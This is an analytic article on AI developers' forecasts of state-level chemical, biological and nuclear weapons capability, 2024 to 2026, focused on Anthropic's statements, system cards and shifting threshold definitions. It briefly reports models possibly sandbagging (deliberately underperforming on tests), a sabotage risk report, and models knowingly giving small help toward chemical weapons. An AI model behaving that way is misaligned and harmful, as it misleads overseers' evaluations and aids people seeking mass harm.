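# AI developers' forecasts of state-level weapons capability, 2024 to 2026, and how they fared

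## The highest weapons tier and what counts as a forecast of it

In their published safety policies, companies that build the most capable AI models name dangerous levels of capability in advance and promise stronger protections once a model reaches one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the policies generally have two levels. The lower level concerns help to people with basic technical training, and the higher concerns help to expert teams and state weapons programmes. Between 2024 and 2026, developers and their leaders said publicly how soon a model might reach the higher level. They also published assessments of the models they later built, so the forecasts can be compared with what followed.

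Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made such a forecast in April 2024. Pressed for a guess on The Ezra Klein Show, in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), he said that ASL-4 could come "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's graded sets of safeguards, and Amodei expected the fourth to apply to models that greatly strengthen states such as North Korea, China or Russia. He added that Anthropic had not yet fully specified ASL-4. The company added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes to its policy on 31 March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

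By December 2026 about half of Amodei's range had passed. Between June and November of that year Anthropic assessed four Claude models (Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2) and placed all of them below its highest weapons threshold. The newest, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such assessments in detail, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), so its assessment of Mythos 5.2 is probably still the latest.

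The evidence does not yet show that Amodei was wrong. His forecast range runs to the end of 2028, he said "could", and Anthropic now applies a different threshold from the one he described.

### Uplift and the two tiers

Both weapons levels are based on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person or group could achieve without it. Uplift depends on the baseline. A model that repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Amodei's baseline in 2024 was a Google search. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its lower level. Against that baseline, a model from 2026 may add a great deal even if it adds little to what rival models of its own year offer.

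Uplift also depends on who receives the help, which is why developers keep separate tiers. Roughly, the danger is the number of actors able to make an attempt, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. Help to novices raises the number of actors and their chances of success, but the weapon is still a known one. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), saying that a model that helped people with, say, an undergraduate science degree could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep pace.

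AI help for experts and states mostly increases the damage they could do. These actors are few, and some could build known weapons without it. The worry is that AI would let them build something new, or build it much sooner.

State programmes are also harder to help. In 2024 Amodei called it "much harder than enabling random people". A state programme has trained staff, laboratories and a budget, and its scientists already know what a student would need months to learn. To make a difference, a model has to supply something the programme lacks, which could be speed or expertise too scarce to buy easily. Anthropic has come to stress expertise. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document reporting the model's tests and the developer's risk judgements), Anthropic described rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, models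 can get better at explaining known science for several generations without coming any nearer to the upper tier. If the real constraint is the volume of skilled but ordinary work, models may get there sooner, because they already do ordinary work fast.

"State-level" is a convenient but imprecise label for the upper tier. Anthropic's 2025 wording concerned moderately resourced state programmes, whereas OpenAI's concerns an expert working on a novel threat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers at MCNAIR, paraphrases Anthropic's current threshold as concerning a well-resourced team that could use a model to replace extremely specialised expertise. A private group with enough money seems to qualify. The companies also use different names for their tiers, and Anthropic's names have changed between years.

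| Developer and period | Novice tier | State-level tier | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 | Chemical, biological |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | High | Critical | Chemical, biological |

Only one row includes nuclear weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate research category, with no High or Critical level. If a model could help with these, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, since much of the relevant information is classified. A forecast about "CBRN" weapons therefore covers a different set of weapons from a forecast about "biological and chemical" weapons, even when both concern a company's top tier.

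### From tests to a published determination

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards but does not necessarily have to withdraw it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the novice tier required ASL-3, which combined protections against misuse and against non-state attackers stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for the state-level tier, including security good enough to stop states from stealing the weights, but left the details to a later update. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at High before outside release, and for a model at Critical even during development. It has committed to halting further development at Critical until it has specified those safeguards.

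The protections can affect which products a developer offers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for access to Mythos.

A determination is the published judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff first check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they tested fully. The model meets this test if it shows a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. It then gets a comprehensive assessment, which in practice combines automated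 tests with exercises in which people, some of them specialists, try to get dangerous or difficult work out of the model. Subject experts write up the findings, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, makes the decision. Anthropic then publishes a system card. Since February 2026 it has also published periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

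OpenAI's process has more steps. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

Going from test results to a decision is the least mechanical step. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran exercises with 16 participants on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on rare-earth elements, apparently as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 participants in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These figures suggest a large gain in speed, though participants' opinions of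 what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than a comparison group. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found the model poor at identifying what was new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic had to weigh the gain in speed against this poor judgement, and the published passages give no formula for doing so. MCNAIR noted that the previous model's determination also rested mostly on failures of strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in exercises run by people.

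A determination can come out as "crossed", "ruled out" or "cannot rule out". "Crossed" means that the model has the capability, and "ruled out" means that the evidence shows it is below the threshold. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests no longer show the model is safely below the threshold, so it may or may not be above. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not make the required showing that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had surpassed it. "Cannot rule out" therefore leads to the same safeguards as "crossed", although the two are very different results for anyone checking a forecast of capability.

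Anthropic's wording distinguishes treating a model as having a capability from judging that it does. In June 2026 the company wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the novice tier. The verb fit because, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop weapons. Anthropic used "treat" again for Claude Opus 5 in July. By September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" those capabilities.

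At the upper tier, unlike the lower one, doubtful cases are judged not to cross the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. It is debatable whether such a weak negative determination would have counted as the "required showing" under the 2025 policy. Anthropic had by then replaced that policy with a comprehensive rewrite, whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

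### Date forecasts and next-model warnings

Developers have made two kinds of specific statement about reaching their top tiers. A date forecast names a year or range of years in which a model may reach a threshold, as Amodei's did. A next-model warning is a statement that a coming model may cross a threshold, or that the developer may be unable to rule this out. Other statements are vaguer. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was on the cusp of systems that would "soon" be able to create meaningful risk of severe harm, but it didn't specify a year, a model or a single kind of harm.

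A warning about a company's next model can usually be checked soon. Amodei estimated in 2024 that the industry would produce a new generation of models every four to eight months, and a company that issues a warning may already have seen early results from the model. For both reasons, a correct warning shows less foresight than a correct date forecast made two or three years ahead, though it is still useful to the people who must prepare safeguards. A warning that dangerous capabilities will be hard to rule out can also come true when a model has none, for instance because the tests have become too easy to settle the question.

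Anthropic has declared a threshold met partly on the basis of a forecast, though the threshold was for AI research, not weapons. In February 2026 it noted that an earlier version of that threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. By the autumn it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the current version, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Declaring a threshold met therefore doesn't necessarily show what present models can do. Anthropic has made no such declaration for CB-2 in the determinations described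 here.

A checkable forecast needs a defined event, a date, a probability and someone to judge the outcome. Few public statements by company leaders have all four, and it would be unfair to expect them in a podcast, but the missing parts limit how much anyone can learn from what happens.

The event is the hardest to define. Amodei's 2024 description of ASL-4 also covered models close to surviving and copying themselves without human help, so his forecast could have come true for reasons unrelated to weapons. The weapons threshold has since changed, with Anthropic revising its wording on novel weapons in May 2026, according to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). It also matters whether the forecast concerns a capability, a declaration or the adoption of safeguards, since a cautious company may adopt the safeguards first.

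A forecast must specify when it will count as failed, as well as when it may succeed. For a range of years, it fails if the predicted capability has not appeared by the last day of the last year. "The next model" is an unclear deadline because the next release may not be more capable. Claude Opus 5 followed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by about a month, but Anthropic did not consider it more capable overall than Fable 5, so a low result for Opus 5 would be weak evidence against a warning issued in June.

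Without a probability, "could happen" is compatible with every outcome. If Amodei had given a 70 per cent chance of ASL-4 by the end of 2028, its absence by then would count against his forecast and in favour of one that had said 10 per cent. Even then, a single outcome would prove little, since events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten.

In nearly every case so far, the developer that made the forecast has also judged it. Outsiders can check that judgment only if they know what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have put the model over that threshold.

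## Anthropic's forecasts of when it would need state-level protections

In an April 2024 interview, Amodei gave the clearest date forecast for ASL-4 from anyone at Anthropic. When interviewers asked him about the levels again, in November 2024 and March 2025, he gave dates only for ASL-3. In November 2025 Anthropic began warning in its system cards that it might soon be unable to show that a model was below the state-level tier. Before these forecasts, in July 2023, Amodei had warned the US Senate that people might misuse AI models for biology.

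### Amodei's range of 2025 to 2028

The interview came out on 12 April 2024, according to a listing for The Ezra Klein Show. According to the transcript, which a blog reproduces as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Klein doubted that companies would ever hand over control of a very powerful technology. Amodei replied that such issues would become serious at around ASL-4, adding "that's not a date and time". Klein asked what the level meant, and then how many years away it was if Amodei "just had to guess". Amodei put ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025 and said, "I think A.S.L. 4 could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028."

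When Klein remarked that this was fast, Amodei said that he was "truly talking about the near future", but added, "I don't know. I could be wrong." He gave no probabilities and did not indicate whether he thought 2025 or 2028 more likely, or how surprised he would be if ASL-4 came after 2028.

Models at the two ends of the range would be very different, given how fast he expected them to improve. He predicted a new generation every four to eight months, which would put the start of 2025 one or two generations away and the end of 2028 seven to fourteen away. He also expected training costs to rise from about $100 million for the models of that spring to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

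Amodei's range for ASL-4 was an informed guess based on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He told Klein that his only evidence for the trend continuing was that it had held for the last few years. That is reasonable evidence about general ability, but Amodei cited no measurement connecting general ability to how much a model helps a state weapons programme. Even for the lower-level risk, the misuse of models for biology, he said "we don't have any direct hard evidence".

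Amodei was less specific about what he was forecasting than about when it would happen. He suggested that a model might qualify as ASL-3 if it accounted for 20 per cent of the total risk of biological attack, or raised that risk by 20 per cent, but he gave no number for ASL-4. Earlier in the interview he had said that ASL-4 would cover autonomy and probably persuasion. On the misuse side, he worried about states improving their "offensive capabilities in various military areas" enough to gain a substantial geopolitical advantage, which could include hacking or conventional arms. Weapons of mass destruction clearly fall within that description, but he did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by name, so treating his answer as a forecast about them reads a good deal into it.

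In the interview, Amodei also used 2025 and 2027 as hypothetical examples, not forecasts, when arguing about how governments and companies might come to accept restraint. He imagined reaching 2025 and demonstrating "something truly scary" about bioweapons, and he said that stopping development for a year in 2027 would probably be feasible.

### Later interviews dated only ASL-3

Lex Fridman asked Amodei on 11 November 2024 when Anthropic would reach ASL-3 and ASL-4, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei said the timing was "hotly debated within the company". He said he would not be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025, thought 2024 was still possible, and would be "very, very surprised if it was 2030". Fridman then moved on to how the company would respond, and Amodei did not answer the question about ASL-4.

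The remark about 2030 concerns ASL-3 and puts no limit on when the higher level might arrive. It is easy to apply to the wrong level because Fridman had asked about both at once.

Later in the conversation, Amodei said that Anthropic would not specify ASL-4 until it had reached ASL-3. This may be why he gave no date, although ASL-4 had also been unspecified seven months earlier, when he gave Klein a range. He neither repeated nor withdrew that range.

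He said more about what ASL-4 would mean. For misuse, a model would make an already knowledgeable state actor more capable, or would become the main source of such a risk, so that anyone attempting an attack would rely mainly on a model. For autonomy, he now spoke of "some amount of acceleration in AI research capabilities", whereas in April he had described models close to surviving and copying themselves in the wild.

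Amodei also expected testing to become less reliable at ASL-4, because models might be smart enough to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Anthropic would then need evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had become harder to rule out that a model needed ASL-4 protections, as he had predicted, but it gave different reasons.

In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, asked at what level the risk became existential and how Anthropic would know that it had reached level three (ASL-3). Amodei gave a timeframe only for ASL-3, saying "We may actually hit that this year" (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

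At the same event, Amodei said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four" years, and put his confidence at about 70 or 80 per cent. Counting from March 2025, that means 2027 to early 2029, which overlaps with the later part of his range for ASL-4. He didn't connect the two forecasts, though a model with a laureate's grasp of biology might have the scarce expertise that a weapons programme would want. He also noted that such models would face restrictions in the physical world, which a weapons programme faces too. He gave a probability for this forecast of general capability, but not for any of his statements about ASL-4 in these interviews.

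Amodei also told Froman that if Anthropic feared someone would "do something evil with model six", it could hope to see early signs in model five. He added that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. This limits how far anyone can trust a warning based on the previous model.

### Warnings in the system cards

At the end of March 2025 Anthropic adopted CBRN-4, its threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, so its later statements concerned a more definite event than Amodei's had. In the first of these, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it believed its models were "significantly far away from the CBRN ASL-4 threshold", but described its work on how such a threat might arise as preliminary. It did not estimate when its models would reach the threshold.

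When Anthropic launched Opus 4, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out severe bioweapon risks from the model, specifically that it would help a novice terrorist.

Six months later, in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was much less comfortable about the upper tier, CBRN-4. It judged that the model did not cross that threshold, but said the rule-out was less clear than it would like and warned that a clear one "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

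The company gave two reasons. One was the model's progress, mainly in a trial in which Opus 4.5 helped experts more than earlier models had. The other was a gap in Anthropic's knowledge. To cross CBRN-4, a model would have to raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. Partly because of restrictions on access to information, Anthropic had only a limited understanding of such programmes, the capabilities that mattered to them, and how those capabilities would translate into real risk, and it attributed a large part of its uncertainty to this.

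A developer that does not know where a capability threshold lies may become unable to rule it out well before any model reaches it. Governments presumably hold much of the missing knowledge, which better tests of the model would not supply. The shift from "significantly far away" to doubt about ruling the threshold out in six months is therefore weak evidence that models had come most of the way to it, and better evidence that Anthropic had become less sure how far away it was.

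The warning was more concrete for people preparing safeguards. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, the 2025 policy treated the model as if it had, so state-level protections could have been triggered even if no model was able to help a state. Anthropic said it was prioritizing threat models, evaluations and safeguards for that threshold, which is consistent with taking its own warning seriously.

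In January 2026, Amodei published an essay about the dangers of AI. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he looked a few years ahead, saw "a serious risk of a major attack" and thought casualties could run into the millions. He was adding up small chances over a great many people, which is also the reasoning behind the novice tier. He was forecasting an attack rather than a capability, and good safeguards could prevent an attack even after models had acquired the capability. Another passage discusses states, particularly China, but the danger it describes is AI-enabled authoritarianism, and Amodei gives no date or weapons threshold for it.

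Anthropic repeated its warning about CBRN-4 in nearly the same words in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It said that clearly ruling out that threshold "may soon" be difficult or impossible, and that it had again ruled it out less clearly than it would like.

The repeated warning adds less evidence than it seems to. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a set of biology tasks, but in the trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and its users made slightly more critical errors. In November, Anthropic had presented an improvement in that trial as a sign of general progress that might soon make rule-outs impossible. In February, it again called the result "an indicator of general model progress", even though the trial had gone slightly the other way. By then the warning probably rested more on the broad trend and Anthropic's doubts about the threat model than on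 anything particular to Opus 4.6.

With each release, a developer can repeat a warning that something may happen "soon", which pushes the expected date back. In November 2025 Anthropic thought it might soon be unable to clearly rule out CBRN-4. Three months later it ruled out CBRN-4 for a new model and again said "soon". It then dropped the CBRN-4 threshold the same month, so the second warning had almost no time to come true under the rules it referred to. In July 2026 Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 5.

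### The AI-research route to ASL-4

ASL-4 always covered more than weapons. In both of his 2024 interviews, Amodei described one route to ASL-4 through misuse by states and another through the model's own autonomy. When Anthropic adopted CBRN-4 in March 2025, it also split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold was for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was for a model that could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale.

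Anthropic used "ASL-4" for three different dangers in the Opus 4 card, which made confusion likely. One was the lower research threshold, which it called "ASL-4 autonomy". Another was hacking, where the threat model was that AI would let states with few resources operate like the most capable attackers.

The number in a threshold's name also did not match the protections it required. At "ASL-4 autonomy", Anthropic required only ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. It required at least ASL-4 security only at the higher research threshold, called "ASL-5 autonomy" in the same card, and expected to need ASL-4 security for CBRN-4 as well. Someone who heard in 2025 that a Claude model was close to ASL-4 would have had to know whether this referred to autonomy or CBRN weapons to tell if Anthropic was about to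 need state-level protections.

The company's warnings about AI research were also the stronger of the two. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores above which the company could no longer easily rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold. None of the 18 Anthropic staff it surveyed, all heavy users of the model, believed that it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Still, Anthropic thought it plausible that models with very effective scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) "may not be very far away" from the threshold.

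The corresponding phrase for Opus 4.6 was "may be close". None of the 16 people in the new survey thought the model could do the job with existing or near-term scaffolding, but some thought it already could with powerful enough scaffolding. Anthropic changed its assessment on AI research between the two cards, but its warning about weapons stayed almost word for word the same.

In the conclusions of its Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", referring to its thresholds for both AI research and CBRN weapons. It quoted the sentence again in the next card. Without its context, the sentence can be read as a warning about either one alone.

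Mowshowitz distinguished between autonomy and weapons in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of that model's card. He wrote that Anthropic expected in practice to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy, while it was still prioritising preparations for ASL-4 on weapons.

News coverage in February 2026 made the distinction harder to see. Anthropic had just released a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging the work people gave it. NDTV quoted a post in which the company said it had known when it released Opus 4.5 that later models would come near its ASL-4 threshold for AI research. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with the report's finding that, in certain computer-use settings, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse and had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways".

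Anthropic had not said that Claude was approaching ASL-4 for chemical weapons, though someone who read both stories could easily have concluded this. The chemical-weapons finding was about what the models were willing to do, and did not show that they could give a state programme anything it lacked. Anthropic had written the report because of the AI-research threshold. With Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report for every future model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to decide whether a borderline model had crossed that threshold.

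The confusion also affects how to judge Amodei's range. He told Fridman that ASL-4 on the autonomy side required only some acceleration of AI research. By that description, ASL-4 could arrive within the years he had given Klein without any Claude model crossing a weapons threshold.

### Which statements could be checked as worded

The table gives each statement in order of date. None of them attaches a probability to the state-level tier.

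| Date | Speaker and place | Words | Time given for the state-level tier | Checkable as worded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Amodei, The Ezra Klein Show | "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028" | 2025 to 2028 | Partly |
| November 2024 | Amodei, Lex Fridman Podcast | "hotly debated within the company" | None; dated only ASL-3 | No |
| March 2025 | Amodei, CFR | "We may actually hit that this year" | None; dated only ASL-3 | No |
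| May 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4 card | "significantly far away from the CBRN ASL-4 threshold" | None | No |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4.5 card | "may soon be difficult or impossible" | "Soon" | Partly |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay, quoted by Axios | "a serious risk of a major attack" | None; "a few years" for an attack | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | "may soon be difficult or impossible" | "Soon" | Barely; CBRN-4 ended that month |

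Amodei's range ends on the last day of 2028. A model that crosses a state-level weapons threshold by then will prove him right. If none does, most listeners would fairly count the forecast as a miss, although it would not be strictly disproved, because he said only "could". Either way, a judge would first have to choose the weapons route and the version of the threshold to apply.

The November 2025 warning was easier to test, because Anthropic had to decide whether it could rule out CBRN-4 for each new model that it fully assessed under the policy. But the warning referred to a "clear" rule-out, a term Anthropic never defined. Anthropic had already described the rule-out for Opus 4.5 as less clear than it wanted, so the warning was arguably partly true when it appeared.

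## How the wording of Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added its state-level threshold in March 2025 and had worded it in three different ways within fourteen months. Forecasts and warnings from 2024 to 2026 that sound alike may therefore concern different thresholds. For example, a prediction that a model would cross Anthropic's top weapons threshold by 2028 would have referred to a different event after each revision.

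Suppose a country with a modest weapons programme employs a team of experts led by one of the world's few leading specialists. An AI model lets the team do four years' work in two, but the model cannot replace the specialist. If she left, the team would get stuck even with the model. Whether this model crosses the threshold depends on which version of Anthropic's policy applies.

| Version | Who is helped | How much help | Size of harm | Weapons | Does the invented model cross? |
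|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No answer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No state-level weapons threshold | None | None | None | No answer |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for instance by speeding up existing work | No minimum | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes, as worded |
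| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help | Far beyond COVID-19 | Chemical, biological | Depends on the weapon |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing scarce, world-leading expertise | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Chemical, biological | No |

Anthropic did not change the threshold in the versions between these. Version 2.2 dealt with insiders who might steal a model, 3.1 mostly with the threshold for AI research, and 3.2 with outside review. None of the five changes Anthropic listed in version 3.4, of July 2026, concerns this threshold. On 2 December, Anthropic still gave 3.4 as the current version.

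### ASL-4 before it had a definition

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It had loosely modelled the scheme on US biosafety levels, but noted that, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic included some early thoughts on ASL-4 and warned that its guesses about higher levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". This policy was in force when Amodei gave Klein his range of 2025 to 2028.

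ASL-3 was the closest thing to a test for the invented model. A model qualified if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, whether by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic expected this risk to come first from non-state attackers. The invented model might have counted as ASL-3 in 2023, because halving the time a weapons programme needs lowers its costs, but nobody could have said whether it was ASL-4.

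Version 2.0, from October 2024, still had no threshold for state weapons programmes. The announcement, *Anthropic's Updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described "two key Capability Thresholds", one of them for AI research.

Two other changes in version 2.0 affected what a forecast of ASL-4 meant. "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, and Anthropic now used it only for safeguards. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. A forecaster was then predicting the staff's judgement and could not name a test score that would settle whether the forecast was right.

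### March 2025: a boost to state programmes

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold in version 2.1, defining it as the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Its examples of uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers.

The invented model fits the example about acceleration. Unless doubling a team's speed doesn't count as substantial, the model crosses CBRN-4 as Anthropic worded it, even though the team still needs its specialist.

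This was the broadest of the three wordings in most respects. It set no minimum for the harm a weapon could do, so faster work on a known chemical weapon could count just as faster work on a new pathogen could. It was narrow only about who received the help, since even a well-funded private group did not qualify. Forecasting that this threshold would be crossed would have meant predicting that some model would give a middling state's weapons programme a large boost of almost any kind.

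In practice, Anthropic seems to have applied the stricter test in its Opus 4.5 system card, which was whether a model could lift a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the first tier. Doubling a programme's speed would not necessarily make it first-tier, so a model that did so might have met the published definition but failed this test. This difference matters to the later dispute over whether Anthropic changed its threshold or only wrote down how it had been interpreting it.

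Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor updates clarifying which capabilities would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3. In the same version, it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

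### February 2026: damage far beyond COVID-19

Under version 3.0, a model reached the top weapons tier if it could significantly help threat actors make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with potential damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of such actors. In the policy, Anthropic calls this threshold "novel chemical/biological weapons production". The shorter name, CB-2, matches a heading in that month's Risk Report, "CB weapons threat model 2".

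The new wording covered help to private groups as well as states, but it was much narrower about harm. A weapon now had to be capable of far worse than COVID-19, which killed millions of people. CBRN-4 had set no minimum level of harm, and in 2023 Anthropic had used the word "catastrophe" for events that killed thousands.

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how one could do more damage than a pandemic. Anthropic still named them, but in practice the threshold probably applied only to biological weapons. The model no longer crosses the threshold if the invented team is making a known nerve agent, however much time it saves. It probably does cross if the team is working on a pathogen that could cause something far worse than COVID-19, since halving the time is significant help in the ordinary sense.

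The threshold no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. If the hypothetical team had been building a nuclear weapon, the model would have crossed CBRN-4 but could not have crossed CB-2, regardless of speed. Nuclear weapons are among the few that could plausibly meet the higher minimum for harm, so that change does not explain the omission.

Neither the threshold's text nor the changelog gives a reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the reasoning. In 2023 Anthropic had noted that some of the four CBRN domains would become "more or less relevant for evaluation over time", and in version 3.0 it said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritised most. Both remarks are consistent with a decision to drop nuclear weapons, but neither mentions one. Secrecy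 is another possible motive, though this is a guess based on OpenAI, which cites classified information to explain why it treats nuclear risk separately. As recently as November 2025, Anthropic had included a section on radiological and nuclear risks in its card for Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 has another threshold that could still cover nuclear work. It applies to models that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as one such field, so under this wording the invented model might meet the threshold if its team were large and good enough. But Anthropic wrote that for now it would evaluate this threshold only for AI research, so when it told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it was making no claim about weapons.

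Version 3.0 also changed what would happen after a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards. For CB-2, it promised protections "at least as strong as" those of ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and recommendations to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes a commitment to at least ASL-3 protections. Anthropic moved the stricter standard, under which even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following these on its own. It now uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards on existing models. As a result, the policy has not defined "reaching ASL-4" as an event since February 2026, so it can no longer be used to judge whether a forecast of that event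 came true.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite mostly concern safeguards. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote, in a note to the current version, that it had found listing specific controls for future models "overly rigid". These arguments may justify changing what Anthropic does when a model crosses a threshold, but they do not explain why the threshold now requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19, or why expert-backed teams replaced state programmes in the wording.

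The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.1, doubt alone could trigger the safeguards for the next tier. In the current version, Anthropic commits only to discussing in its Risk Reports "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", so it can conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold while still being in doubt.

### May 2026: replacing a leading specialist

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. To cross the threshold, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could take a new agent from design to deployment, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

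Anthropic clarifies these terms in footnotes to version 3.4. The footnotes presumably date from May, since the company lists no later change to this threshold. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential to cause consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

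Two of these terms make the threshold easier to reach. The minimum harm fell from far beyond that of COVID-19 to roughly the same level. Because the comparison is with 2023, all capabilities AI has gained since then count toward the threshold, even if rival models already have them.

The rest of the wording makes the threshold harder to reach. Only one kind of help now counts, and it has to be enough for the team to complete the whole project. Anthropic now calls the team "well-resourced", where earlier versions said "moderately resourced", but a few million dollars and some recent graduates would be very little for a national weapons programme. The model would therefore have to supply more than it would for a stronger team.

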